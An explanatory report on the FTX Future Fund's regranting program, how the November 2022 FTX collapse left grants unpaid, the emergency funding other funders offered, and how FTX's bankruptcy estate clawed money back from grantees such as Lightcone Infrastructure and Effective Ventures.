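# The FTX collapse and its effects on Future Fund regrantors and grantees

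## The Future Fund's regranting program and its end in November 2022

The FTX Future Fund was a charitable fund that drew on the fortune of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX. For eight and a half months in 2022, it funded AI safety research, pandemic prevention and other work meant to improve humanity's long-term prospects. It let more than a hundred outsiders, known as regrantors, choose many of the recipients. After FTX failed in November 2022, the Fund's staff resigned, promised grants went unpaid, and people who had already received money faced demands to return it.

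FTX was an exchange where customers could trade and deposit digital currencies. Its founder, Sam Bankman-Fried, was a prominent supporter of effective altruism, a movement whose followers try to use evidence and calculation to work out how their money and careers can do the most good. The Future Fund said in its launch announcement that Bankman-Fried had set out at age 20 to "earn to give", which meant making as much money as possible so that he could give it all away.

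Bankman-Fried was also the main donor to the FTX Foundation, the Fund's parent. Three colleagues made major contributions: Caroline Ellison, co-chief executive of Alameda Research, FTX's sister trading company; Gary Wang, FTX's chief technology officer; and Nishad Singh, FTX's head of engineering (job titles from Blockworks' *FTX Launches Philanthropic Fund With Plans To Deploy at Least $100M*). The Fund therefore had no major backer whose wealth was clearly separate from FTX and Alameda.

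The Fund launched on February 28, 2022, with plans to give away at least $100 million within a year, and perhaps as much as $1 billion. It was run by Nick Beckstead, who had earlier worked at Open Philanthropy (since renamed Coefficient Giving), then the largest funder of AI safety work. The rest of the founding team were Leopold Aschenbrenner, Ketan Ramakrishnan and the philosopher Will MacAskill, one of the founders of effective altruism. Avital Balwit joined them by June.

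### Three routes to a grant

The Future Fund team treated 2022 as a year for testing ways to give money away at scale. *Future Fund June 2022 Update* (Beckstead, leopold and colleagues, 2022) describes the three methods the team had used by then ("leopold" was Aschenbrenner's user name on the Effective Altruism Forum, where the team posted its news).

The Fund advertised an open call for proposals on the day it launched and gave people three weeks to apply. Staff and advisers then sorted through more than 1,700 applications and funded 69 of them. The Fund also made staff-led grants to projects that employees came across and thought were good ideas. The Centre for Effective Altruism, which runs conferences and supports student groups, received about $14 million in staff-led grants.

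A regrant is a grant that a regrantor recommends and a funder pays. The Future Fund gave discretionary budgets to regrantors outside its staff, and the staff would "presumptively approve" their recommendations after checking them for problems. The staff mostly looked for reasons to stop a regrant, whereas with open-call applications they judged whether the project was good enough to fund.

The Fund gave $15 million to Longview Philanthropy, a grantmaking organization, to spend on grants of its own. Beckstead and colleagues counted that sum as staff-led but also called it another experiment with regranting. The Fund also had more than 50 "grant recommenders", who had no budget but could send in suggestions on a short form and received some deference. It assigned people to be regrantors or grant recommenders partly at random.

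### From budget to payment

Regranting was meant to find good projects and promising people that large funders might miss but a researcher or organizer may know about. The program began with about 20 regrantors in late February and grew to more than 100 in early April. The Fund set aside over $100 million for a six-month trial.

Each regrantor first received a budget, which was permission to recommend grants up to a certain sum and lapsed after six months. The original announcement, *The Future Fund's Regranting Program* (leopold and Beckstead, 2022), gave the usual range as $250,000 to a few million dollars. By June the range started at $100,000, and more regrantors had budgets near the bottom of it than near the top.

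The Fund gave regrantors basic written guidance but little other help. Regrantors came up with the grant ideas, dealt with the grantees and were responsible for the quality of their own work. The Fund's team wanted new projects and people, and warned that it was less likely to approve money for organizations that effective altruist funders already supported.

The regrantor then recommended the grant, and staff screened it. They looked mainly for possible harm, conflicts of interest and bad effects on the surrounding community, and checked that the grant fitted the Fund's charitable mission and tax-exempt status. Regrantors could recommend people they knew. Aschenbrenner, answering a question under the announcement, said that they had to disclose any conflict of interest and that the Fund might reject a grant because of one.

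Approval usually took no more than 72 hours. In one case the Fund cited as a success, a regrantor read a paper on the Biological Weapons Convention by Braden Leach, a law student at Berkeley, and offered to fund Leach's full-time work on biosecurity policy. The Fund approved the $175,000 grant within 24 hours, in time for Leach to choose it over a pending offer from a law firm. Speed was the attraction, but it also meant that a person could turn down a job because of a day-old approval from a funder that had existed for only months.

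Once staff had approved a regrantor's recommendation, the Future Fund was responsible for getting the money to the grantee; the regrantor did not handle it. Regrantors were not employees of the Fund and had no authority to speak for it. A grantee might therefore have dealt almost entirely with a regrantor who could not make commitments on the Fund's behalf.

The Fund paid regrantors for the volume and quality of their grantmaking, and part of the payment depended on whether the Fund later backed the projects they had seeded. It could also top up the budgets of active regrantors. Manifund, a later regranting platform that started with about $2 million, chose to begin with volunteers. Its founder suspected that the Future Fund's scheme had created bad incentives, but gave no example. Paying by volume does reward regrantors for recommending more grants, though tying part of the payment to later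 support also rewarded them for choosing projects the Fund would want to back.

The regrantors' names stayed private. When readers of the post by Beckstead and colleagues asked for a list, Ryan Carey replied that publishing one would let applicants game the system. Another commenter, Gavin, expected that public regrantors would come to suspect every new acquaintance of flattery, but acknowledged that secrecy risked nepotism and weak accountability.

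### What the program had funded by June

By mid-June 2022 the Fund had made 262 grants and investments worth about $132 million, including 168 regrants worth about $31 million. The table splits the total by route, using figures from Beckstead and colleagues. The dollar columns do not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Route | Grants | Value | AI grants | AI value | Grants under $50,000 | Grants of $500,000 or more |
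|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regrants | 168 | $31M | 60 | $11M | 110 ($2M) | 11 ($23M) |
| Open call | 69 | $27M | 15 | $5M | 6 (under $1M) | 14 ($15M) |
| Staff-led | 25 | $73M | 1 | $5M | 3 (under $1M) | 16 ($71M) |
| All | 262 | $132M | 76 | $20M | 119 ($2M) | 41 ($109M) |

AI work depended on regrantors far more than the rest of the portfolio did. Regranting supplied 60 of the 76 AI grants (79 percent) and $11 million of the $20 million in AI funding (55 percent), compared with 23 percent of the money across all the Fund's areas. The $11 million probably includes a $5 million grant to Ought, a nonprofit building a research assistant called Elicit on top of a language model, since the grant's stated purpose was to reduce alignment risk. If so, the other 59 AI regrants totaled about $6 million and averaged roughly $100,000 each.

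Of the 168 regrants, 110 were for less than $50,000. Together these came to about $2 million, an average of about $18,000 each. The 11 largest totaled $23 million, nearly three quarters of all regrant money. Many of the small grants went to people at the start of their careers. More than 20 grants of $3,000 to $20,000 paid for university students' summer research and study, mostly in AI safety. Others supported researchers doing AI safety work, such as Thomas Kwa, who received $37,500.

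More than half of the regrantors had made no grants by mid-June, while a few had used up their budgets and received more.

### A trial without a verdict

The Future Fund's staff called regranting the model they were "currently most excited about", and thought they would otherwise have missed most of the opportunities it funded. Regranting took less than half as much staff time per dollar as the open call, although that comparison excludes the hours regrantors put in.

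As their main check on waste, they estimated that about 80 percent of regrants, by dollar volume, were ones they would probably have been happy to make without deferring so heavily to the regrantor. This is weak evidence about the 110 small grants, which relied most on local knowledge. They accounted for only about 6 percent of the money, so all of them could have fallen in the doubtful 20 percent without changing the estimate. The people who designed the program also made the estimate themselves, some ten weeks after the program's expansion, when few of the projects had results to show. Beckstead and colleagues acknowledged these limits, marking several of their findings "too early to tell".

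The Fund planned a fuller review when the trial ended, at the end of September or in October. Parker Whitfill, commenting on the June update, pointed out that the partly random choice of regrantors resembled the random assignment of judges to court cases, which economists use to isolate the effect of the judge. With this design, the Fund could have scored the grants a few years later to learn which kinds of regrantor chose best.

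The Fund appears never to have published that review. On October 18 a reader commented on the original announcement to ask whether the program had finished, and got no answer there. When Manifund later explained its own program, its only source for the Future Fund's opinion of regranting was "a 2022 retro", which seems to mean the June update.

Totals for the months after June are uncertain too. Fortune (2022) reported that the Fund had awarded $160 million by September 1. ChainCatcher's *The FTX charity fund Future Fund has committed over $210 million* (2022) treats that sum as the staff's share and adds more than $50 million promised by regrantors. This may count the regrants twice, because the Fund's June total of $132 million already included them, and the further grants it expected to make soon, about $25 million, would bring that total to $157 million. Most likely, regrants had passed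 $50 million by September and the Fund's total was between $160 million and $210 million. Manifund's later figure of about $100 million distributed through regranting matches the amount set aside for the trial and probably overstates the amount granted.

All of these are sums awarded or promised, so they do not show how much money had reached grantees. By December 2022 the Fund's online database was gone. Smith (2022), in *How can I access information about FTX Fund grants*, found copies in the Internet Archive, but their lists seemed shorter than expected.

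### November 2022

On November 2 the news site CoinDesk reported that Alameda's balance sheet consisted largely of FTT, a digital token that FTX itself had issued. If FTT lost its value, Alameda would lose much of its apparent wealth. Customers rushed to withdraw their deposits, and by November 8 FTX had stopped paying them out. Binance, a rival exchange, provisionally agreed to buy FTX that day but backed out the next. Bankman-Fried's personal fortune fell by nearly 94 percent, according to *Team behind Sam Bankman-Fried’s charity FTX Future Fund have quit* (Reynolds, 2022).

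Clearer Thinking, an organization that makes online tools for better decisions, had run a contest to hand out regrants. That week, its team posted the lessons it had learned from evaluating more than 630 proposals and choosing 37 finalists, then had to add a note about the events at FTX to the top of the post.

The Fund's whole team resigned on Thursday, November 10. Beckstead, Aschenbrenner, Balwit, Ramakrishnan and MacAskill signed an open letter saying they had resigned "earlier today". Some accounts date the resignation to November 11, but Reynolds, writing that Friday morning, placed both the resignation and the letter on Thursday.

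The Future Fund's team resigned because they could no longer do their work or process grants, and because they had "fundamental questions about the legitimacy and integrity" of the businesses that financed the Fund. They condemned any deception or dishonesty by FTX's leaders "in the strongest possible terms", but did not accuse anyone of fraud outright and said they did not yet have a full picture of what had gone wrong.

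Beckstead, Aschenbrenner and three colleagues wrote that there were likely to be "many committed grants that the Future Fund will be unable to honor". Committed grants are those the Fund had approved or promised, whether or not it had paid out any money. The five did not quantify the commitments at risk, separate wholly unpaid grants from partly paid ones, or advise people who already held FTX money whether to spend it.

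The former staff offered help in a personal capacity. They no longer worked for the Fund, so they could not release money or confirm promises on its behalf. They set up an email address for grantees and said they would answer questions as best they could and were exploring ways to help. They did not mention the regrantors, many of whom had been the main contact for their grantees.

On Friday, November 11, FTX, Alameda and more than a hundred related companies filed for bankruptcy in the United States, and Bankman-Fried stepped down as chief executive. The filing date mattered to grantees who had already been paid, because under bankruptcy law creditors can try to recover payments made within certain periods before that date.

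## Unpaid commitments and the emergency money offered in their place

The Future Fund left about $90 million of promised grants unpaid, a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News. If the Fund had promised between $160 million and $210 million in total, as the September reports suggest, it never paid roughly half. The $90 million figure comes from this one anonymous source, but the source also knew how often the Fund updated its website and that a bankrupt FTX subsidiary had supplied millions of dollars of its grant money.

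The Fund's website did not reliably show who was still waiting for money. It listed roughly 200 recipients but was due for its quarterly update when FTX failed, so recent grants were missing. It also included at least one grant that never went ahead. In May the Fund had offered $485,000 to MITRE, an American research organization, for work on bioweapon security, but MITRE decided not to finalize the grant and asked the Fund to remove it from the site. Our World in Data, which publishes statistics on global problems, turned down $7.5 million after looking into the offer. Neither organization would tell Bloomberg why.

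### From a recommendation to money in the bank

A grantee's prospects depended on how far the grant had progressed by November 10, when the staff resigned. People whose regrantor had recommended a grant that staff had not yet approved were in the weakest position, because a recommendation did not commit the Fund to anything. There were probably few such people at any one time, since staff usually approved regrants within days. Others may have been talking to a regrantor who had not yet submitted a recommendation. People in either position had no commitment to show another funder, only a regrantor's opinion that the idea was good.

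Even approval gave a grantee little protection. *Collapse of FTX deprives academics of grants, stokes fears of forced repayment* (Howcroft, 2023) describes the case of Korbinian Kettnaker, who had won a $158,000 Future Fund grant for a PhD in the philosophy of computer science at the University of Cambridge. Tuition cost about £27,000 a year and his stipend was £18,000, so the grant would have covered roughly three years of a four-year course. He began in October without having received the money, which he expected in time for his first end-of-term bill.

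Kettnaker did not at first connect the news about FTX with his own funding. Then, he said, "this distant piece of world news and my life suddenly interlocked". His college gave him until January 31 to find another source of money. He found none, asked to put his place on hold for the rest of the academic year, and left on February 1. He had started the course relying on the approved funding.

It is hard to say how many others were in his position. Howcroft counted at least 20 researchers at leading universities with Future Fund grants of more than $100,000 each, and over $13 million for university-linked projects in total. But those numbers come from the Fund's announcements, which did not separate grants it had paid from those it had only promised.

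Grantees who had received only part of their money lacked the rest of the sum they had planned their projects around, and FTX's creditors might want back the part they had. Nonlinear, a small effective altruist organization that soon set up an emergency fund of its own, may have been one of these grantees. The Future Fund's website listed a grant to it, which a commenter put at $250,000. In comments under *Announcing Nonlinear Emergency Funding* (Woods, Spartz and Spartz, 2022), Drew Spartz named the Future Fund among the sources that had given Nonlinear money, while an intern, Minh Nguyen, wrote that Nonlinear had "lost $250k" from it. A partial payment would explain both statements, but neither Spartz nor Nguyen mentioned one.

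Grantees who had been paid in full could need replacement money as badly as those who had received nothing, if they did not feel free to spend their grants. 1Day Sooner, which works on pandemic preparedness and access to vaccines, had received its full payment, $25,000 in May and $350,000 in August, but it set the larger sum aside.

Anyone still waiting for a grant would have had a claim in the bankruptcy only if the promise was legally binding and one of the bankrupt companies had made it. Neither point was clear. In April 2023 FTX's representatives declined to tell Howcroft whether the FTX Foundation, the Fund's parent, was in the bankruptcy proceedings. Payment records do not settle this either. 1Day Sooner's $25,000 came from North Dimension Inc., one of the bankrupt companies, but paying one grant does not show that it had promised to pay others. Even people with a valid claim would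 have had to wait alongside FTX's other creditors, so a claim would not have helped a student who had to find funding by the end of January.

### What the regrantors lost

Many of the regrantors' budgets had probably lapsed before FTX failed. The six-month budgets issued between late February and early April expired between late August and early October unless the Fund renewed them. Any budget still open in November became worthless when the staff resigned.

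Regrantors also stood to lose the part of their pay that depended on the Fund later supporting projects they had seeded. After the staff left, nobody could decide on that support, so regrantors lost the chance to earn this pay even if their projects did well.

The collapse also put regrantors in an awkward position with the people they had encouraged. A worried grantee would naturally have turned to the regrantor first, but regrantors could neither release money nor say with any authority whether a promise still stood. Few could probably have covered the loss themselves, because leopold and Beckstead had tended to choose people without easy access to funds. These conclusions follow from the program's rules. The secrecy about regrantors' names makes it hard to establish how many of them lost pay, or what they told their grantees.

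### Nonlinear's emergency fund

Within days, other funders began offering bridge funding, short-term money to keep a person or project going until it finds lasting support. The table compares Nonlinear's offer with three larger sources, Open Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) and the Long-Term Future Fund. SFF is a grantmaking program financed mainly by Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn. The Long-Term Future Fund mostly makes small grants to individuals and projects, and its figures come from its payout report (Bergal, Zhang and colleagues, 2023).

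| Funder | Money on offer | Who could apply | Speed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonlinear | Under $10,000 each | Future Fund grantees whom a small sum would help substantially | Ten-minute form, reply as soon as possible | About 10 approvals from about 40 applications by December 4 |
| Open Philanthropy | No stated limit | Affected grantees working on AI risk, biosecurity or longtermist community building | By the applicant's deadline, otherwise about six weeks | $753,162 for individuals' career transitions, plus grants to organizations |
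| SFF | Double the usual budgets for fast grants | Charities and projects that a charity hosts | Ahead of the next regular round | Unclear |
| Long-Term Future Fund | Ordinary grants, averaging about $37,000 | People and projects focused on the long-term future | Median of 29 days | Stricter standard from the end of 2022 |

Woods and colleagues at Nonlinear posted an offer of emergency funding on November 13, two days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. They were inspired by Fast Grants, a program that had funded Covid work. They said the money would come from themselves or from donors who had volunteered to help, not from FTX.

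Nguyen, who helped plan the fund, wrote that it prioritized personal emergencies and work that would otherwise stop. About eight applicants needed an answer in less than a week, and one needed it in under three days. Ten grants of less than $10,000 total less than $100,000, about a tenth of a percent of the $90 million the Future Fund left unpaid. One such grant could cover someone's rent while they looked for other funding, but it could not replace a grant like Kettnaker's.

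One commenter asked whether bridge funding might end up with FTX's creditors. In the commenter's example, an organization had received $100 from the Future Fund and spent half before Nonlinear gave it $10. The commenter asked whether the bankruptcy estate, if it demanded the full $100, could take all $60 the organization had left. Another commenter replied that any such demand was months or years away, so an organization that expected to still have the bridge funding by then probably did not need it.

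Most of the discussion was about Nonlinear itself. An anonymous commenter alleged that Kat Woods and Emerson Spartz had mistreated employees and interns and had not provided promised pay and mentoring. The commenter described this as gossip without hard evidence. Woods denied the claims about pay and offered to show bank records. She said that one former employee had been spreading many of the accusations, but accepted that this person was not the only unhappy former employee. Some people who had worked with the team defended it. Nguyen, who had met Woods only once, for two hours, posted his figures in the same discussion, partly to give a more favorable picture of Nonlinear.

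### Open Philanthropy's pause and its call to grantees

Open Philanthropy had far more money than Nonlinear, but by November 13 it had paused most new commitments on AI risk, biosecurity and the growth of the effective altruism community, the kinds of grants that Future Fund grantees needed. It had no money in FTX, but it expected many of those grantees to turn to it. *Our Progress in 2022 and Plans For 2023* also reports that Open Philanthropy's own assets lost almost half their value over 2022. Holden Karnofsky, then its co-chief executive, wrote that it would have to raise the standard a grant had to meet to be worth its cost. Open Philanthropy would keep its existing promises and could still make urgent grants, especially small ones, that seemed very likely to meet the new standard.

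Readers disagreed about how many of the Future Fund's projects deserved rescue. One argued that FTX funding did not prove a project's worth, and that three-month exit grants would let people move on without keeping weaker projects alive for years. Another pointed out that the people and ideas were as good as before and only the money had gone, so an extra dollar should now do more good than usual. Both would have funded the best projects and let others go. The second commenter suggested asking the Fund's former staff which grants they were most enthusiastic about and starting with those, and Open Philanthropy did take advice from the former staff.

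In its call for applications, Open Philanthropy promised to judge affected grantees by the same standard as everyone else, while considering the value of stability and continuity, but warned that it might turn down a sizeable fraction of them. The call was open to people still waiting for some or all of their money, people who wanted to set aside what they had received, and anyone whose funding the collapse had otherwise affected. That last group included people who had expected a regrant from an organization that the Future Fund had promised to finance. One applicant reported that the form told people to attach what they had already sent to the Future Fund instead of writing anything new.

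One reader suggested that Open Philanthropy could help more cheaply by guaranteeing to cover any money that grantees later had to pay back. Open Philanthropy's staff did not expect to offer this. Another commenter said a guarantee could backfire, because creditors would probably not sue a penniless graduate student but might well sue one whose losses a rich foundation had agreed to cover. The commenter still saw some merit in the idea, since replacing a whole grant costs as much as a guarantee would if repayment were certain.

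Ajeya Cotra, who had only started making grants for Open Philanthropy in October 2022, did much of the work. According to *New roles on my team* (Ajeya, 2023), Cotra was soon working full-time on "FTXFF bailout grants" and did not return to a more normal program until about late January. Cotra was also Open Philanthropy's only grantmaker focused mainly on technical AI safety until October 2023, so the rescue probably delayed some AI safety projects unrelated to FTX.

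The total Open Philanthropy paid out through the call is unclear. It recorded $753,162 for the career transitions of individual grantees, but this is a minimum because many other recipients, such as organizations, were listed on separate pages. Berger named the program as one of the year's grantmaking highlights but did not say how much it had cost. Five months after the call went out, a reader asked in the comments how many grants had resulted, and nobody replied. The career-transition money, at least, resembles the exit grants the first commenter had proposed, since it helped people move on to something else.

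### A higher bar

The pause ended around the turn of the year, as Karnofsky explained in *We're no longer "pausing most new longtermist funding commitments"* (2023). To set the new funding bar, his team ranked nearly all of Open Philanthropy's longtermist grants from the previous 18 months, along with some from FTX-linked funders, and divided the list into tiers. It then worked out how much it could spend each year if its longtermist money were to last another 20 to 50 years. At a real return of 5 percent, spending about 8 percent of the starting capital each year would make the money last 20 years, and spending about 5.5 percent would make it last 50.

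Open Philanthropy decided to fund all grants in the top four tiers and some in the fifth, such as those that took little time to investigate. By dollar value, about 40 percent of its own recent longtermist grantmaking fell in the top four tiers and about 70 percent in the top five. Karnofsky's best guess was that 55 percent would have met the new standard. He called the exercise "very messy" and did not say how the Future Fund's grants had ranked.

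Karnofsky still expected total longtermist spending to stay level or rise, because so many good projects now had no funder. But a Future Fund grantee who applied that winter had to meet a standard that nearly half of Open Philanthropy's own recent grantmaking would have failed, and that the Future Fund had never used to select its grantees.

The Long-Term Future Fund became stricter too. Bergal and colleagues estimated that its new bar would have ruled out 28 percent of the grants it had made earlier in 2022, assuming its ratings had stayed consistent. Applications rose from an average of 69 a month in 2022 to 90 a month in early 2023. By July 2023 the fund had about $990,000 in reserve, roughly one month's spending, and had put on hold about the weakest 40 percent of the grants that still cleared its bar. It was also not fully separate from Open Philanthropy, which had supplied about 45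 percent of its funding in 2022.

SFF responded by speeding up its grantmaking. Tallinn doubled the budgets for SFF's speculation grants, fast grants that outside advisers, called speculators, recommend between regular rounds. The main round apparently stayed the same size, so the change mostly made money available sooner. SFF could pay only charities and projects hosted by a charity, so it was a poor fit for students and independent researchers, who had received many of the Future Fund's smaller grants.

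Other schemes were open to individuals but also had limits. The Vitalik Buterin fellowship for PhD students working on AI safety offered up to five years of support, but its deadline was November 15, four days after FTX filed for bankruptcy. One AI safety microgrant round offered up to $2,000 a person from a total of $6,000.

### Regranting after the Future Fund

Regranting survived on a smaller scale. By June 2023 the team behind Manifold, a prediction market site, was moving into regranting. Their platform, Manifund, started with about a fiftieth of what the Future Fund had set aside for its trial. Lightspeed Grants, a fast program financed mainly by Tallinn, relied on about five evaluators instead of a large network of regrantors. It recommended $9.62 million in grants in the second half of 2023, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) counted as part of a $21.29 million round. SFF's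 speculation grants, which began before FTX failed, come closest to the Future Fund's model. *SFF's Speculation Grants Program* gives the example of a speculator named Alice, whose $200,000 budget is an entry in a spreadsheet and who never receives the money. In February 2025 the program had about 40 speculators with a combined budget of around $20 million.

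## Clawback: what the bankruptcy estate could demand and what it recovered

Some grantees had to work out whether they could keep the money they had already received. FTX's bankruptcy estate, meaning its remaining assets and legal claims, could seek clawback, the recovery of money that FTX had paid out before it failed. Bankruptcy law allows this to stop a failing company from paying its favorites first or giving away assets at its creditors' expense. A recipient may have to repay money even if it did nothing wrong and has already spent it.

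### Preference claims and fraudulent transfer claims

A preference claim lets the estate recover certain payments made in the 90 days before the bankruptcy filing. Under section 547 of the US Bankruptcy Code, the estate must show that the company was insolvent, that the payment went to a creditor to settle an existing debt, and that the creditor received more than it would have in a liquidation. Courts presume the company was insolvent during the 90 days unless the recipient shows otherwise. Suppose a company with $100 left owes two suppliers $100 each and pays one of them in full a week before filing. The estate can take back the $100 and give each supplier $50.

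FTX filed on November 11, 2022, so its 90-day preference window began on August 13. But preference claims don't apply easily to grants, because a gift doesn't settle a debt unless the donor already had a legal duty to make it. A binding promise could therefore support a bankruptcy claim by a grantee who was still waiting for money, but it could also expose a grantee to a preference claim if the money had just arrived.

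Under section 548, a fraudulent transfer claim can cover payments made in the two years before the bankruptcy filing. Section 544 also lets the estate use state laws, which typically allow four years. To prove actual fraud, the estate must show that the company made the payment intending to hinder, delay or defraud its creditors. An innocent recipient can still face the claim because the test concerns the payer's intent.

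Constructive fraud requires no bad intent. The estate has to show that the company received less than "reasonably equivalent value" for a transfer and that it was insolvent, or in similar financial trouble, at the time. A donation from an insolvent company usually meets both conditions.

### Why grantees had few defenses

A recipient who acted in good faith can keep a payment to the extent that they gave the company value in exchange. Most grantees could probably show good faith, but value was harder to show, because an AI safety project might benefit the world without giving FTX anything of value for its creditors. A grantee could argue that FTX had bought good publicity, but the estate's lawyers treated that publicity as part of the fraud.

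People who received FTX money second-hand had a better defense. When FTX paid a charity that then made its own grant, section 550 protects the second recipient if it gave value, acted in good faith and did not know that the estate could undo the first payment. The value did not have to go to FTX. A regrantor's involvement did not make a grantee a second recipient, because regrantors never held the money. A grantee could still argue that the FTX Foundation was the first recipient, but the estate's lawyers maintained that the foundation and the bankrupt companies were really a single entity.

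The Religious Liberty and Charitable Donation Protection Act of 1998 protects ordinary charitable donations from this kind of claim. It covers gifts of up to 15 percent of the donor's gross annual income, and larger gifts if they fit the donor's usual pattern of giving. It did not help FTX's grantees because it applies only to gifts from "natural persons", meaning people rather than companies. It also blocks only constructive fraud claims, so even an individual's gift is not protected if the estate can prove actual fraud.

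Oliver Habryka, who runs the nonprofit Lightcone Infrastructure, thought extending the law to companies and foundations would have been a substantial improvement. Another commenter in the same online discussion replied that Congress would then have to decide how large a protected corporate gift could be, and that a limit based on income would have to work for both technology companies and grocery chains, which have huge sales but thin profits. The commenter also doubted that any reasonable limit would have covered gifts as large as the Future Fund's.

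### Demand letters and lawsuits

The estate's lawyers usually began with a demand letter, which costs little to send but cannot force anyone to pay. To sue, the estate files a complaint with the bankruptcy court. The recipient must then respond or risk losing by default, and the court can order repayment. The estate can also ask the court for a subpoena, which compels a recipient to hand over information but not money.

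A court-appointed examiner reported in 2024 that the estate had collected about $70 million from more than 50 nonprofits through negotiation, without suing them. The estate's main law firm, Sullivan & Cromwell, had listed more than 1,200 charitable donations by FTX companies. It pursued them in order of size, starting with the largest, and worked with a second firm, Landis Rath & Cobb, on smaller ones. It concluded that the smallest were not worth pursuing because the cost would probably exceed the recoveries.

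It is unclear how large a grant had to be for the estate's lawyers to sue over it. Many people with grants of less than $50,000 received letters, but a letter did not mean that a lawsuit would follow. The Future Fund's many regrants below $50,000 were poor targets for a lawsuit because they averaged about $18,000, which would pay for only nine hours of the lawyers' work at the $2,000 hourly rate one commenter gave.

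### The Lightcone Infrastructure case

Lightcone had received enough money to be worth suing. It runs the discussion site LessWrong and the AI Alignment Forum, where researchers publish AI safety work. Lightcone is legally a project of its fiscal sponsor, the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a Berkeley nonprofit, so the estate's lawyers sent their letters to CFAR.

The bankruptcy estate sought about $4.9 million that FTX and its foundation had paid on six dates in 2022. Protos' *FTX chasing $5M spent on 'right-wing' conference venue* (2024) lists $2 million for March and $2.9 million in total for 14 later transfers. Subtracting the payments itemized in the complaint leaves about $400,000 for July 8 and September 20 combined.

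| Date in 2022 | Amount | Purpose | Within 90 days of filing |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 3 | $2M | Grant | No |
| July 8 | Part of about $400,000 | Apparently a grant | No |
| July 13 | $500,000 | Hotel deposit | No |
| August 18 | $500,000 | Hotel deposit | Yes |
| September 20 | Rest of the $400,000 | Apparently a grant | Yes |
| October 3 | $1.5M in ten transfers | General support | Yes |

Between $2 million and $2.4 million fell within the 90-day preference window, including the August payment, which was inside it by only five days. But the estate did not rely on this window. PacerMonitor's docket for *FTX Trading Ltd. et al v. Center for Applied Rationality et al* (2024) shows that the estate classed the suit as a fraudulent transfer case with "other" claims and did not use the court's separate category for preferences. All six payment dates fell within the two-year window for fraudulent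 transfer claims.

The two $500,000 payments went to a title company, which handles the money in property sales, as a deposit on the Rose Garden Inn. Lightcone was buying this Berkeley hotel to turn it into a conference venue, now called Lighthaven. The estate's lawyers described the $1 million as a loan with no repayment in FTX's records. Habryka replied that Lightcone had never owned the money and that the title company still held it. The sale closed on November 4, a week before the bankruptcy, and by the time the deposit was due back, nobody at FTX was answering. Both accounts could be true, because a deposit still held by the title company would not appear in FTX's records as repaid.

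The two sides also disagreed about whether the grants had helped pay for the hotel. The estate's lawyers alleged that a material portion of the October grant had gone toward buying and renovating it, but only "upon information and belief", a legal phrase for something a party suspects but has not yet proved. Habryka told reporters that no FTX funds went into the purchase. The complaint also described a $20 million loan from a company owned by Jaan Tallinn, enough to cover the $16.5 million price and $3.5 million of repairs. That makes Habryka's account of the purchase plausible, although an organization can easily move money between projects.

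The estate's lawyers said CFAR had ignored them for months in 2023 and replied only after they asked the court in October to order it to provide information. Habryka admitted ignoring some of the messages. He had spent months choosing a bankruptcy lawyer, and the lawyers he interviewed advised him to wait because the estate might use anything he told it against him. He later came to think this advice was "kind of a mistake".

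Lightcone had spent almost all of the roughly $4 million in grants by the time FTX collapsed, mostly on its websites and a shared office, and by early 2023 it had run out of money. Habryka asked Open Philanthropy and SFF for money to return to FTX's creditors. Open Philanthropy declined, and SFF's grant barely covered Lightcone's existing liabilities.

Lightcone eventually offered the estate about $700,000 of its roughly $900,000 in assets and cash, or about 17.5 percent of the grants. Habryka said the estate rejected the offer without a counteroffer. The estate sued on May 13, 2024. The defendants included Lightcone Infrastructure, Inc., a separate company that Habryka had set up for future projects and whose bank account had received $50. *Nonprofit Wants Out Of 'Fatally Flawed' $5M FTX Suit* (Lever, 2024) reports that the Berkeley nonprofit asked the court in July to dismiss the suit as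 "fatally flawed".

Lightcone and the estate settled later that year for $1.7 million, before the court had ruled. Habryka gave the terms in Lightcone's end-of-year fundraising appeal, *(The) Lightcone is nothing without its people* (2024), where he wrote that Lightcone had returned around half of its FTX funding, though $1.7 million is about 43 percent of $4 million. Legal fees took another 15 percent of the funding, or about $600,000. Lightcone's total cost of about $2.3 million was more than three times its original offer. By holding out, the estate gained about $1 million before its own legal costs.

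Tallinn and the Survival and Flourishing Corporation, SFF's parent organization, supplied the $1.7 million that went to FTX's creditors. Of this, $410,000 was in effect a gift, and the other $1.29 million was an advance on donations that would otherwise have paid for Lightcone's later work. Tallinn expects to pay only half of what SFF and similar programs recommend for Lightcone until the withheld half adds up to $1.29 million, which would take $2.58 million in recommendations.

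### Settlements by other recipients

Effective Ventures, a pair of charities, one American and one British, that housed the Centre for Effective Altruism and other projects, repaid far more. They paid the estate $26,786,503, equal to everything they had received from FTX and its foundation in 2022. About $22.5 million came from the American charity and $4.2 million from the British one. The examiner's $70 million probably includes this settlement, in which case the other nonprofits paid an average of less than $1 million each.

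In return, the estate gave up its claims to about $2.7 million that the American branch had received in 2018 and 2019. One commenter in a discussion Habryka started about the settlement thought these claims were weaker, because nearly all the money dated from more than four years before the bankruptcy and it would have been harder to show that Alameda was insolvent in 2018. The settlement papers also suggested that Effective Ventures' grantees might have extra defenses, and that suing many of the smaller ones would cost more than it was worth.

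GiveWell, which recommends charities that mostly work on global health, received $1.5 million of FTX money through another charity, the New Venture Fund, and passed it on to its recommended charities in May 2022. The estate proposed that GiveWell and the New Venture Fund each repay half, less legal and administrative costs. In May 2024, GiveWell paid $625,000 from its unrestricted funds, which ensured that the estate would not pursue the charities that had received the money. This was 42 percent of the grant, but the estate was also seeking money from the New Venture Fund, so it may have recovered most of the $1.5 million.

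The estate pursued some AI safety groups without going to trial. The Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, which supports researchers working on threats to humanity's survival, announced that it had returned all its FTX funds in a settlement.

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit, received at least $6.5 million from FTX in 2022. On October 25, 2023, the estate asked the court for permission to subpoena the center's records, according to Bloomberg Law's *FTX Moves to Subpoena AI Safety Group for Donation Information* (2023). FTX's lawyers had spoken to the center by phone in August and exchanged emails with it in early October, but they said it had not voluntarily accounted for the payments, according to crypto.news' *FTX probes $6.5m payments to Center for AI Safety*. There is no clear public record of a lawsuit or repayment. The center may have settled privately or signed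 a tolling agreement, a contract that pauses a legal deadline while the parties negotiate.

### The November 2024 deadline

The estate generally had two years from the bankruptcy filing to sue, which gave it until November 2024. Neither a demand letter nor ordinary negotiations extended this deadline. A grantee the estate had not sued by then was probably safe under US law, with some exceptions.

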